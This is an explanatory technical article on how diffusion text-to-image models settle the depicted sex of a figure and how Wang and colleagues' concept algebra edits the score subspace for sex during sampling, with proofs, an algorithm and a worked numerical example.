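# Changing the mix of men and women in generated images by editing a concept subspace

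## How a text-to-image model settles the sex of the person it draws

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, and many later systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. A prompt that asks for a person often doesn't specify the person's sex, and the resulting pictures can heavily favor one sex. For "a portrait of a mathematician", Stable Diffusion draws a man almost every time.

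Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, showed how to change the apparent sex of the people a model draws without retraining it or adding a word about sex to the prompt. At every step of generation, a numerical signal called the score steers the picture. Their method replaces the part of the score that concerns sex and keeps the rest. For portraits of a mathematician, they took the replacement from the score for "a person", and the portraits became a mix of men and women. For "a portrait of a nurse", they used the average of the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", and the figures became androgynous. They present both results as sample images, without counts.

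Both replacements seem designed to produce balance, yet one produced variety from picture to picture and the other produced ambiguity within each picture. Knowing what the score is, and when during generation a figure becomes a man or a woman, helps explain the difference.

### From noise to picture

Training begins with images and their captions. The training program takes a clean image *y*₀ and blends it with random noise ε, drawn from a normal (bell-curve) distribution:

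$$y_t = \alpha_t\, y_0 + \sigma_t\, \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1.$$

The index *t* measures how far the damage has gone. At small *t* the picture is slightly grainy; at the largest *t* almost nothing of it survives. The network receives the noisy image, the value of *t* and the caption *x*, and it outputs an estimate of the noise, written ε_θ(*y*ₜ, *t*, *x*), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training changes the weights so as to shrink the average squared error

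$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(y_t, t, x) - \varepsilon\big\|^2 .$$

In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the trained network to a "noise detective" that can never be certain of the original clean picture, because many clean pictures could have led to the same noisy one. The guess with the smallest squared error is the average of all of them. Under heavy noise, the network's implied picture of the clean image is therefore a blur of everything compatible with the caption, including both men and women if the caption allows both.

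Predicting noise turns out to be the same task as estimating the score. The score of an image is the gradient of its log-probability, ∇ log *p*(*y*). It has one number for every number in the image, and each gives the rate at which the log-probability rises as that part of the image changes. If one imagines a landscape in which likely images lie high and unlikely ones low, the score is the arrow that points uphill. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, state the relation between the two quantities, which in the present notation is

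$$\varepsilon_\theta(y_t, t, x) \approx -\sigma_t\, \nabla_{y_t} \log p_t(y_t \mid x).$$

The minus sign appears because noise moves an image away from the likely region, while the score points back towards it. Since σₜ is known at every step, either quantity can be calculated from the other. Wang and colleagues use the score in their mathematics and the predicted noise in their program. Using the score also avoids an impractical calculation. Finding the probability of one image would require adding up the weights of all possible images, but that total is the same for every image, so it drops out when the gradient is taken.

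Generation runs the damage in reverse. The program draws an image of pure noise, and the network predicts the noise in it. Removing that noise gives a provisional estimate of the clean picture,

$$\hat{y}_0 = \frac{y_t - \sigma_t\, \varepsilon_\theta(y_t, t, x)}{\alpha_t}.$$

The program moves only part of the way towards this estimate. In the classic procedure, it then adds a little fresh noise and repeats the cycle at a lower noise level. According to Lai and colleagues, that procedure typically took 1,000 steps. Current open models often use 20 to 50. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

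Only the noise is random. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, so it fixes the initial noise and any noise added later. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) treat a generated image as a function of the prompt and the seed. The same prompt and seed give the same picture, while a new seed gives a different one. If an experimenter keeps the seed and changes one word of the prompt, any difference between the two pictures comes from that word. Wang and colleagues also keep the seed fixed when they compare their edited images of mathematicians with the originals.

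### When the figure becomes a man or a woman

The early steps of generation set a picture's overall structure and largely determine the person's sex, while the later steps fill in detail. Chakraborty and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same seed, one of a man and one of a woman in the same occupation, and examined the provisional clean images during generation. Within the first 10 to 20% of the steps, the difference in layout between the two pictures had reached about 80% of its final size. The requested gender became recognizable at about the same time.

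They also started generating images with a prompt for one gender and then switched to the prompt for the other. The gender requested after the switch appeared in only 50 to 81% of the images from three models, Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. In a fourth model, PixArt-Σ, gender formed later and the early steps did not constrain it in the same way. These prompts all named a gender, so the experiment does not directly test prompts that leave it unspecified, but the same mechanism should apply to them. Each prediction depends on the current noisy image. Once a faint outline resembles a man slightly more than a woman, most of the clean pictures compatible with it show men, and the next step makes the outline look more like a man.

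A small chance difference in the noise can thus decide the sex of one figure, but it is not obvious that the network learns the right proportion of men and women over many seeds. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, compared two simple distributions with the same two separate humps. One hump held 80% of the probability in the first distribution and 50% in the second. Without noise, the scores of the two distributions are almost identical except in the gap between the humps, where training examples are scarce. This is because the uphill direction on a hump is the same however much probability the hump contains. Noise widens the humps until they overlap, and then the scores differ in places where there are plenty of examples. For Gaussian humps, the paper proves that, under mild conditions, a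 small error in the learned scores means a small error in the share. It also finds that a poor choice of noise levels can give the larger hump too large a share. The information about proportion is at the intermediate noise levels, so an edit meant to change the proportion has to act while the picture is still blurred.

### How the prompt enters

A separate neural network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors called the text embedding. The image network receives this embedding instead of the words. Some systems use several encoders. HiDream-I1-dev, an open model from 2025, has four, including the language model Llama 3.1. For a given prompt, the embedding stays the same throughout the run, while the score changes at every step along with the noisy image. One can therefore intervene on the embedding before generation begins or on the score during generation.

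Words in a prompt bring associations about sex into the embedding even when they do not mention it. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues asked six open models for portraits of five hospital professions, with and without an adjective before "portrait", and made 100 images for each combination. FLUX.1-dev drew 5 men among 100 surgeons when asked for a "beautiful portrait" and 67 when asked for a "corporate portrait". *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the commercial model GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men for "a person" and mostly women for "someone", although both terms seem neutral.

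Used plainly, the prompt has a rather weak hold on the picture, and most systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced. During training the program now and then replaces the caption with an empty one, typically for a tenth of the examples. The network thereby learns two predictions, one that uses the prompt and one for images in general. At generation time the program computes both and exaggerates the difference:

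$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(y_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(y_t, t, x) - \varepsilon_\theta(y_t, t, \varnothing)\big].$$

Here ∅ is the empty prompt and *w* is the guidance scale. At *w* = 0 the prompt has no effect. At *w* = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it moves the prediction past that point, further in the direction of the prompt. (The *w* in Ho and Salimans is one less than the *w* used here.) Vandewiele and colleagues used guidance scales between 1 and 8 for their six models. Some newer models are trained to output the guided prediction directly, so they need one pass through the network instead of two.

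Guidance makes images match their prompts better but also makes them more alike, which can change the mix of men and women. As an idealized example, suppose that images in general are half men and half women, that a prompt makes men four times as likely as women, and that nothing else about an image affects how well it fits the prompt. Guidance raises the fit between image and prompt to the power *w*, so at *w* = 3 the odds of 4 to 1 become 64 to 1, and the share of men rises from 80% to more than 98%. Lai and colleagues show that guided sampling does not, in general, draw from the sharpened distribution that this formula suggests, but the share does change in practice. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) measured the proportion of women for 33 occupations at five guidance scales, with 100 images per occupation and three seeds. The proportion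 changed with the scale, and in some occupations guidance led to extreme bias even at commonly recommended settings of 3 to 5. A share of 95% or 99% in the images generated for a prompt may therefore differ from the share in the training pictures, and even from the share the network has learned.

### Skew, mixture and androgyny

A prompt that doesn't specify a person's sex still assigns probabilities to it. Wang and colleagues base their theory on treating a prompt as a set of probabilities over features such as sex, profession and style. The prompt "a woman" puts all the probability on one sex, while "a person" spreads it over both. Each image is an independent draw from these probabilities, so ten men in a row do not make a woman more likely in the next image.

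A handful of images is therefore poor evidence about the probabilities behind them. If a prompt gives a man with 95% probability, a user who asks for four pictures will see four men about 81% of the time, and may well conclude that the model cannot draw a woman for that prompt. A hundred images give a better estimate, but the count still varies by chance. If the true probability of a man is 50%, the number of men will fall between 40 and 60 in roughly 96 batches out of 100.

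Three different sets of 100 images need to be kept apart:

- 95 men and 5 women. This is a skew. For a "neutral portrait" of a hospital director, Vandewiele and colleagues got exactly these numbers from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.
- 50 men and 50 women. This is an even mixture, and the same model produced it for the same profession when the prompt asked for a "beautiful portrait".
- 100 figures whose visible traits lie between those the model draws for men and for women. These are androgynous outputs.

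The skewed set and the even mixture differ only in their proportions of men and women. Every image in both clearly shows one sex, so replacing some of the men with women would turn one set into the other. Such replacements could not produce the androgynous set, in which the individual figures are ambiguous. If viewers rated each figure from 0 (clearly male) to 1 (clearly female), the even mixture and the androgynous set would both average one half, but the ratings would cluster near 0 and 1 in the mixture and near one half in the androgynous set.

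Ordinary prompts seem to produce androgynous figures very rarely. Vandewiele and colleagues sorted their 15,000 images by eye and found no androgynous figures. All 3,000 of their nurses, from six models and five versions of the prompt, were women. Their prompts asked for realistic photographs, and artistic styles might give different results. Even so, their finding makes the androgynous nurses of Wang and colleagues seem more unusual.

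Automatic counts can hide the difference between a mix of men and women and a set of androgynous figures. Many studies use a classifier that must label every face male or female, even an ambiguous one, so it could report 50 men and 50 women for a hundred androgynous figures. The classifier in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) matched human labels on 228 of 229 test images, but those images had all been labelled as one gender or the other, so the result doesn't show how it handles ambiguous faces. Someone has to look at the pictures to tell whether an even count reflects a mixture.

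A generated figure has no body or identity, so there is no fact about its sex or gender beyond what the picture shows. Here, "depicted sex" means the sex that a viewer or classifier reads from the image, and "men" and "women" mean figures that look like men or women. Wang and colleagues write "sex", while most audits write "gender" or "perceived gender" for much the same visual judgement. This report keeps "gender" where a study uses it.

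## How a concept such as sex becomes a subspace of the score

To change only a figure's sex, a program has to isolate the part of the score that concerns sex. Wang and colleagues found a way to do this by adapting an older observation about words.

### Directions between words

A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers that a program learns from the way people use the word in a large body of text. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, showed that one can do arithmetic with these vectors. If one takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man" and adds "woman", the result lies very close to "queen":

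$$v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} \approx v_{\text{queen}}.$$

In the space of word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so one direction stands for the change of sex. Other relations have their own directions. With 1,600 numbers per word, the method answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical puzzles such as "good is to better as rough is to ...", while random guessing would get a small fraction of 1%.

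The regularity is only approximate. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) examined ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father and found that the differences between their vectors aren't parallel, partly because words have several meanings ("man" is also an exclamation) and partly because each pair has its own associations. Still, a single direction *g* accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. Once *g* is scaled to length 1, it can be used to split every word vector *w* in the vocabulary into a gender part (*w*·*g*)*g* and a remainder *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*.

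Wang and colleagues wanted a similar split for prompts. Other researchers have edited sex in the text embedding, but Wang and colleagues represent a prompt by its whole score function, the rule that assigns an arrow to every possible image. This is a much larger object than the embedding's list of numbers, but the network already computes it, so nobody has to train anything new. The score function also depends only on the probabilities of images given the prompt. Two networks with different designs would have the same score function if they had learned the same probabilities, whereas their embeddings might have nothing in common. One can therefore prove things about the score from probability theory alone, if the model has learned the true distribution, as the theory assumes.

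### Prompts as probabilities over concepts

The theory begins with the way captions come about. A person looks at an image, takes in certain facts about it and writes a caption. The variable *C* stands for everything about the image that matters to the person writing, such as whether it shows a mathematician or whether the figure is a man. The colour of the fourteenth pixel is not part of *C*. Since the caption and the image are connected only through *C*, the probability of an image *y* given a prompt *x* is

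$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)\, dc .$$

A concept variable is any quantity that *C* determines, and the concept is the set of values the variable can take. Wang and colleagues treat sex as a concept with two values, male and female. They write *Z* for the concept they want to change and *W* for the one they want to leave alone. In the mathematician example, *W* covers profession, style and so on.

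Most prompts specify very little of *C*. A set of concepts is sufficient for a prompt if, once one knows their values, the wording of the prompt gives no further information about *C*. Profession is sufficient for "A nurse", in their example. The picture will probably show a hospital, but one can infer that from the profession without going back to the words. If *Z* and *W* together are sufficient, the formula becomes a weighted sum,

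$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z,w} p(y \mid z, w)\, Q_x(z, w), \qquad Q_x(z,w) = p(z, w \mid x).$$

The weights *Q*ₓ are the concept distribution of the prompt. For "a portrait of a mathematician", they might be 95% male and 5% female. The prompt affects the picture only through these weights, so two prompts with the same concept distribution are interchangeable. Near-synonyms such as "a person" and "someone" may have different concept distributions.

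Every prompt has a concept distribution, but prompts cover only some of the possible distributions. For example, no English phrase reliably means "a mathematician, with a 37% chance of being a woman". Wang and colleagues therefore assign their representations to distributions instead of prompts, so they can interpret an edited score even when no wording would produce it.

They can now define the property they are looking for. A representation is arithmetically composable for *Z* and *W* if

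$$\mathrm{Rep}(Q_Z Q_W) = \mathrm{Rep}_Z(Q_Z) + \mathrm{Rep}_W(Q_W)$$

for all distributions *Q_Z* over the first concept and *Q_W* over the second, with each term on the right in a fixed vector space of its own. A change in the probabilities of male and female then changes only the first term.

The definition covers only product distributions, in which the value of one concept carries no information about the other. This restriction is harmless when the prompt fixes *W*, as "mathematician" fixes the profession, but it matters more for vague prompts. Suppose that "a person at work" produces 45% male soldiers, 45% female nurses, 5% female soldiers, and 5% male nurses. Half the figures are men and half are nurses, so if sex and profession were independent, each combination would make up 25%. Because they are not, the definition does not guarantee that the score for this prompt is a sum of separate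 parts for sex and profession.

### When the score splits into a sum

The score representation of a concept distribution is the gradient of the log-probability it gives to images:

$$s[Q](y) = \nabla_y \log \sum_{z,w} p(y \mid z,w)\, Q(z,w).$$

When *Q* is the distribution of an actual prompt, this is the ordinary score ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*) that the diffusion model estimates.

It does not split into a sum for every pair of concepts. If two concepts interact in the way they shape an image, no arithmetic on the score can pull them apart. Causal separability is the condition that excludes such interaction. An image *Y* is causally separable with respect to *Z* and *W* if it has features *Y_Z*, *Y_W* and ξ such that

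$$Y = g(Y_Z, Y_W, \xi), \qquad p(y_Z, y_W, \xi \mid z, w) = p(y_Z \mid z)\; p(y_W \mid w)\; p(\xi),$$

where *g* is differentiable and invertible, and the features are unique. Imagine a painter with two assistants. One knows only that the sitter is a woman and designs everything about the portrait that depends on sex. The other knows only that the sitter is a mathematician and designs everything that depends on profession. The painter adds whatever depends on neither, say the fall of the light, and combines the three. If the assistants never need to talk to each other, the concepts are separable. For deer and humans together they would need to, because a male deer has antlers and a man does not.

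The condition concerns how images look, so men and women don't have to be mathematicians equally often. The sex features can also include more than anatomy. If the model generates men and women in different clothes whatever their profession, the clothes belong to *Y_Z*, and an edit to sex will change them too.

Wang and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 states that causal separability makes the score arithmetically composable, once one has subtracted a fixed baseline. The proof is short. Because *g* is invertible, each image corresponds to exactly one set of features. The usual rule for changing variables then turns the probability of the features into the probability of the image:

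$$p(y \mid z, w) = p(y_Z \mid z)\; p(y_W \mid w)\; p(\xi)\; J(y).$$

The factor *J*(*y*) corrects for the way *g* stretches or squeezes space near *y*. It depends on the image but not on *z* or *w*. The next step is to average over a product distribution *Q_Z Q_W*. Since *z* appears in one factor and *w* in another, the double sum breaks into two separate sums:

$$p[Q_Z Q_W](y) = \underbrace{\sum_z p(y_Z \mid z) Q_Z(z)}_{p_Z[Q_Z](y)} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sum_w p(y_W \mid w) Q_W(w)}_{p_W[Q_W](y)} \;\times\; p(\xi)\, J(y).$$

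The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

$$\log p[Q_Z Q_W](y) = \log p_Z[Q_Z](y) + \log p_W[Q_W](y) + \log\big(p(\xi)\,J(y)\big).$$

Taking the gradient term by term gives

$$s[Q_Z Q_W](y) = \underbrace{\nabla_y \log p_Z[Q_Z](y)}_{s_Z[Q_Z](y)} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla_y \log p_W[Q_W](y)}_{s_W[Q_W](y)} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla_y \log\big(p(\xi)\,J(y)\big)}_{s_0(y)}.$$

The first term covers sex, and the second covers everything else the prompt controls. The remainder *s*₀ is the same for every prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the score of a fixed baseline distribution that is itself a product. The difference has exactly the form required by the definition of composability.

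The proof does not guarantee that the sex part is perpendicular to the other part. If the two overlap, removing everything along the sex direction also removes a little of the profession part. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models with a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles that allows for correlations among a model's vectors and is meant to make causally separable concepts perpendicular. Wang and colleagues measure angles in the ordinary way. Lee and colleagues note that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions, so the overlap may be small. But sex and profession both affect the region around a face, so their parts of the score need not behave like random vectors.

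Noise is a more serious complication, because causal separability in clean images doesn't guarantee it in noisy ones. A diffusion model computes scores for noisy images, so Wang and colleagues require separability at every noise level. In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) studied a related technique, which combines the content of several prompts by adding their scores. For clean images, they proved that the combination is correct if the relevant features separate under some smooth invertible description of the image, however complicated. With noise, their proof that an ordinary diffusion sampler will produce the combination requires the step from pixels to features to be a rotation or reflection. Independent noise in the pixels stays independent after such a step, but most other transformations make the noise in one feature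 depend on the noise in another.

In an experiment with images of simple coloured objects, Bradley and colleagues could combine yellow objects with blue, cyan or magenta ones, but not with red, green, brown or gray ones, although the result for clean images applies equally to all these pairs. The features that make a face look male or female are surely not a rotation of the pixels, so we should expect the score to split only approximately for sex. The approximation also has to hold under heavy noise, because the early steps largely determine the figure's sex.

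### Finding the subspace with two prompts

Proposition 3.1 establishes that a sex part exists, but the network outputs only the total. Proposition 4.1 gets around this by comparing two distributions that differ in sex and agree in everything else:

$$s[Q_Z Q_W](y) - s[Q_Z^0 Q_W](y) = s_Z[Q_Z](y) - s_Z[Q_Z^0](y).$$

The part for *W* and the remainder appear in both scores, so they cancel in the difference. The sex subspace at the image *y* is the set of all vectors built by scaling and adding such differences. The choice of the reference distribution *Q_Z*⁰ does not change the subspace, because a different choice only replaces the differences with combinations of one another.

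In practice the differences come from spanning prompts, and Wang and colleagues use "a man" and "a woman". Each prompt's distribution puts all its probability on one sex, and the two distributions should be the same in everything else. The right-hand side of the equation contains no *W*, so a direction found with these prompts should also work for nurses and mathematicians, and they used the same pair for both.

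The requirement that the prompts agree in everything else is hard to meet. If a model's pictures of "a man" include more engineers and its pictures of "a woman" more nurses, the difference between the scores contains some profession as well as sex. In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) measured how much this kind of association can matter. They trained diffusion models on images of handwritten digits whose digit and colour are separable by construction. They then generated particular combinations either by naming the digit and colour together or by adding the separate scores for each and subtracting the score for images in general. The table gives the share of images with the right digit and colour.

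| Training images | Digit and colour named together | Separate scores added |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| Some combinations rarer than others | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Some combinations missing | 33.14% | 7.40% |

In the middle row, the model could draw every combination, but its separate scores reflected the associations in the training images. Photographs of people at work resemble the middle row more than the top one. The figures come from toy images and from adding whole scores, so they don't predict how much such associations would degrade a sex direction, but they show that separable concepts are not enough if the prompts themselves carry associations.

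It remains to ask how many prompts one needs. A distribution over male and female has infinitely many possible proportions, and each proportion gives a different score. Yet at any one image all these scores lie on a single line. Let *q* be the probability of male. Then

$$p_Z[Q_Z](y) = q\,p(y_Z \mid \text{male}) + (1-q)\,p(y_Z \mid \text{female}),$$

and the gradient of its logarithm is

$$s_Z[Q_Z](y) = \pi(y)\, s_Z[\text{male}](y) + \big(1-\pi(y)\big)\, s_Z[\text{female}](y),$$

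$$\pi(y) = \frac{q\,p(y_Z \mid \text{male})}{q\,p(y_Z \mid \text{male}) + (1-q)\,p(y_Z \mid \text{female})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, π(*y*) is the probability that the figure is a man, given both the prompt and what the image already looks like. Suppose the probability of a man given the prompt alone is 95%, but the sex features of the current image are 19 times as likely for a woman as for a man. These cancel, so π(*y*) is one half and the score lies midway between the male and female scores. Whatever the values of *q* and *y*, the score is a weighted average of the same two vectors, so it can move only along the direction that joins them.

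The argument extends to any concept with a finite number of values. With *L* values, the score is a weighted average of *L* vectors, and the weights add up to 1. Starting from any one of these vectors, one can reach every such average by moving along the *L* − 1 directions that lead to the others, so the subspace at each image has at most *L* − 1 dimensions (Proposition 5.1). For sex with two values, it has at most one dimension, and two prompts are enough to find it. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, the compressed form of a 512-by-512 picture has 16,384 numbers, so the edit changes one direction out of 16,384.

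The subspace can also have zero dimensions. An image of pure noise contains no information about whether the final figure will be a man or a woman, so the male and female scores are equal and their difference gives no direction. When a direction does exist, prompts with less extreme proportions of men and women would in theory give the same line, but the difference between their scores would be smaller, so errors in the network's predictions would distort it more. Clear prompts such as "a man" and "a woman" are therefore safer.

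This part of the theory holds under weaker assumptions than Wang and colleagues make. If everything except sex stays the same, the score for any proportion of male and female nurses is a weighted average of the score for male nurses and the score for female nurses. This holds at every noise level, whether or not sex and profession interact. Causal separability becomes necessary when one takes a direction from "a man" and "a woman" and applies it to nurses. Using spanning prompts that name the profession would reduce reliance on that assumption, but would require a new pair of prompts for every profession.

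### More than two values

If androgynous counts as a third value of sex, the three scores can form a triangle, and the subspace is then a plane. Finding the plane requires a third spanning prompt, perhaps "an androgynous person", and the differences between its score and the other two. Without that prompt, an edit could set only the part of the score along the line between male and female, and any distinctive features of androgynous figures off that line would stay as the original prompt set them. If the androgynous score lay on the line, the subspace would be only the line, and the third prompt would add nothing. In either case, the model must have learned which pictures match the phrase without associating it with an unrelated style or age group.

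A graded concept is harder to handle. If a face can be feminine to any degree, the concept has infinitely many values, and Proposition 5.1 does not limit the number of directions. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that visual attributes have meaningful intermediate states and that image generators can draw them, even if people name only a few.

Proposition 5.2 offers help when a concept with many values consists of simpler ones. Wang and colleagues' example is artistic style, which might combine colour, brushwork and texture. If the image features of these components are separable from one another, the dimensions add instead of multiplying:

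$$\dim \mathcal{R}_Z(y) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} (L_k - 1),$$

where *L_k* is the number of values of the *k*th component. With three components of five values each, there are 125 possible styles. Proposition 5.1 would allow 124 dimensions, but Proposition 5.2 allows only 12. To edit the style of the mathematician, Wang and colleagues used spanning prompts that named 28 styles, from Art Deco to Dutch Golden Age, which they had ChatGPT list.

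One could treat sex the same way. If hair length (long or short) and beard (present or absent) vary separately, there are four combinations, which need at most two directions. A bearded figure with long hair would then have its own point in the subspace, rather than lying halfway between a man and a woman. Using a single difference between "a man" and "a woman" changes all such features together.

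### A new direction for every noisy image

The sex direction in the score has to be found separately for each noisy image, unlike the gender direction in a word embedding, which is a fixed list of numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore define the subspace "at *y*". This definition also solves a technical problem. A score function has a value at infinitely many images, and even for a concept with two values, the whole functions do not lie on one line, because the weight π(*y*) changes from image to image. But a sampling program evaluates the score only at the few dozen images it passes through while generating a picture. At each of these, the score is an ordinary vector, so linear algebra applies.

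The chain rule shows why the direction changes. The sex part of the score is

$$s_Z[Q_Z](y) = \left(\frac{\partial y_Z}{\partial y}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{y_Z} \log p_Z[Q_Z](y_Z).$$

The matrix on the left describes how a small change at each point of the image would alter the sex features. If the face is forming in the upper left of the image, the large entries correspond to points there. Another seed puts the face somewhere else, so a direction from the first image would alter a patch of background in the second.

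Studies that looked for meaningful directions without using prompts are consistent with this account. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that a direction in the space of noisy images applies only to the image it came from. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the local directions of different images grow further apart as generation proceeds. Applying one image's direction to another would therefore probably do the least harm in the early steps, when the images still have little structure that could differ.

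Fixed directions do seem to work inside some networks. Many diffusion models have a bottleneck, a middle layer that holds the image in its most condensed form. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) averaged the bottleneck directions for one attribute over 20 random samples, and then over the time steps as well. The two averages had almost the same effect on a real photograph. Wang and colleagues remark that moving their edit from the score to the bottleneck would save a great deal of computation.

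Their proof doesn't cover the activity of a middle layer, because it depends on the score being the gradient of a log-probability, and that activity is not. Whether concepts form straight lines there has to be tested, and the results vary. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that many concepts in image generators do not vary linearly in the network's internal activity. Lee and colleagues list similar exceptions in language models, some of which represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Recomputing the direction at each step requires extra runs of the network, but it lets the sex direction change as the figure takes shape.

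## How the edit is carried out at each sampling step

Once a program has found the sex direction at a noisy image, the edit takes one line of linear algebra. Let Π be the projection onto that direction. In place of the score for the original prompt, the sampler uses

$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I-\Pi)\,s_{\text{orig}} + \Pi\,s_{\text{ref}}.$$

The first term is the original score without its sex part. The second is the sex part of the score for a reference prompt, which is "a person" in Wang and colleagues' mathematician example. They call the method concept algebra.

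### The algorithm

Their Algorithm 1 starts from pure noise and repeats the same cycle at every noise level. For the mathematician, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The network predicts the noise in the current image *y*ₜ five times: with the empty prompt, the original prompt, the reference prompt, and the two spanning prompts "a man" and "a woman".
2. The program subtracts the prediction for "a man" from the prediction for "a woman" and builds Π from the difference. This is Algorithm 2.
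3. It combines the original and reference predictions: ε_cond = (*I* − Π) ε_orig + Π ε_ref.
4. It applies classifier-free guidance: ε = ε_∅ + *w* (ε_cond − ε_∅).
5. It uses ε to take an ordinary denoising step, adds a little fresh noise and moves on to the next noise level.

All five predictions are for the same noisy image, so the program never draws a separate man or woman. The predictions for the spanning prompts only show how this image would have to change to look more like one or the other.

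The edit is the same whether it uses predicted noise or scores, because at any one step the two differ only by the factor −σₜ and so give the same sex direction.

With two spanning prompts, Π is easy to write down. If *d* is the difference and *u* = *d*/‖*d*‖ is the same vector scaled to length 1, then Π = *uu*ᵀ. For the first versions of Stable Diffusion this matrix would have 16,384 × 16,384 entries, or about 268 million, but the program never needs to store it. The edit is equivalent to

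$$s_{\text{edit}} = s_{\text{orig}} + \big[u\cdot(s_{\text{ref}} - s_{\text{orig}})\big]\,u,$$

which takes a single dot product.

Near the start of sampling, the image is almost pure noise and the male and female scores are nearly equal. Their difference *d* is then tiny, and scaling it to length 1 magnifies any error in the network's predictions, so *u* may point in a poor direction. This does little harm because the original and reference scores are also nearly equal at that stage, which makes the term in brackets small.

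For a concept with many values, such as style, the program subtracts one prediction from each of the others and uses the differences as the columns of a matrix. The 28 style prompts that Wang and colleagues used give 27 columns. Similar styles, such as Art Deco and Art Nouveau, will give nearly parallel columns, and the difference between two such columns may be mostly prediction error. The program therefore computes the matrix's left singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the variation among the columns each accounts for. It keeps the fewest top-ranked directions that together exceed a chosen share of the variance. If the singular values were 10, 5 and 1, their squares would be 100, 25 and 1. The first direction would account for 79% of the total and the first two for 99%, so a threshold of 95% would keep two. With the chosen directions as the columns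 of a matrix *Q*, the projection is Π = *QQ*ᵀ. For two spanning prompts there is only one difference, and the procedure gives *u* again.

The style edits also used the original prompt alone for the first 20% of the steps, to preserve the picture's content. The same delay would probably spoil an edit to a person's sex, because the difference between a man and a woman mostly forms in those steps.

### What it costs

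The sex edit runs the network five times per step, compared with twice in ordinary guided sampling, so a 50-step picture takes 250 runs instead of 100. A graphics processor can handle the five runs in each step as one batch, which saves time but uses more memory.

At each sampling step, the edit generally needs three runs plus one for each spanning prompt, so an edit with 28 styles needs 31. Generating the androgynous nurses took six because their reference was the average of two scores. An edit that uses "a woman" as its reference needs four because the program has already computed that score. Wang and colleagues concede that their method is "somewhat burdensome computationally" and present it mainly as a demonstration of the theory.

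### A worked example

Suppose that an image consisted of only three numbers and that the network gave these scores at the current step:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Empty | (1, 1, 0) |
| Original | (2, 1, −3) |
| Reference | (1, 2, 1) |
| "a man" | (1, −1, −2) |
| "a woman" | (1, 2, 2) |

Subtracting the score for "a man" from the score for "a woman" gives the sex direction (0, 3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so *u* = (0, 0.6, 0.8).

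The dot product of the original score with *u* measures how far that score extends along the sex direction:

$$u\cdot s_{\text{orig}} = 0\times 2 + 0.6\times 1 + 0.8\times(-3) = -1.8.$$

The sex part of the original score is that number times *u*, and subtracting it leaves the rest:

$$\Pi s_{\text{orig}} = -1.8\,(0,\,0.6,\,0.8) = (0,\,-1.08,\,-1.44),$$

$$(I-\Pi)s_{\text{orig}} = (2,\,1,\,-3) - (0,\,-1.08,\,-1.44) = (2,\,2.08,\,-1.56).$$

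The reference score needs only the first of these two operations:

$$u\cdot s_{\text{ref}} = 0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 1 = 2, \qquad \Pi s_{\text{ref}} = 2\,(0,\,0.6,\,0.8) = (0,\,1.2,\,1.6).$$

Adding the two parts gives the edited score:

$$s_{\text{edit}} = (2,\,2.08,\,-1.56) + (0,\,1.2,\,1.6) = (2,\,3.28,\,0.04).$$

The first number is still 2 because the sex direction has no component there. The other two numbers have changed, but only along *u*. On the same scale, "a man" lies at −2.2 and "a woman" at 2.8. The edit has moved the score from −1.8, close to "a man", to 2, which is closer to "a woman".

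Guidance comes next. With *w* = 3, the sampler uses

$$(1,1,0) + 3\,\big[(2,\,3.28,\,0.04) - (1,1,0)\big] = (4,\,7.84,\,0.12).$$

Applying guidance to the original and reference scores separately gives (4, 1, −9) and (1, 4, 3). Replacing the sex part of the first with that of the second again gives (4, 7.84, 0.12), because projection is linear. The final result therefore has the same sex part as a guided score for the reference prompt. If guidance exaggerates a preference for men or women in "a person", the edit carries that exaggeration over to the images of mathematicians.

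### Why the gap needs filling

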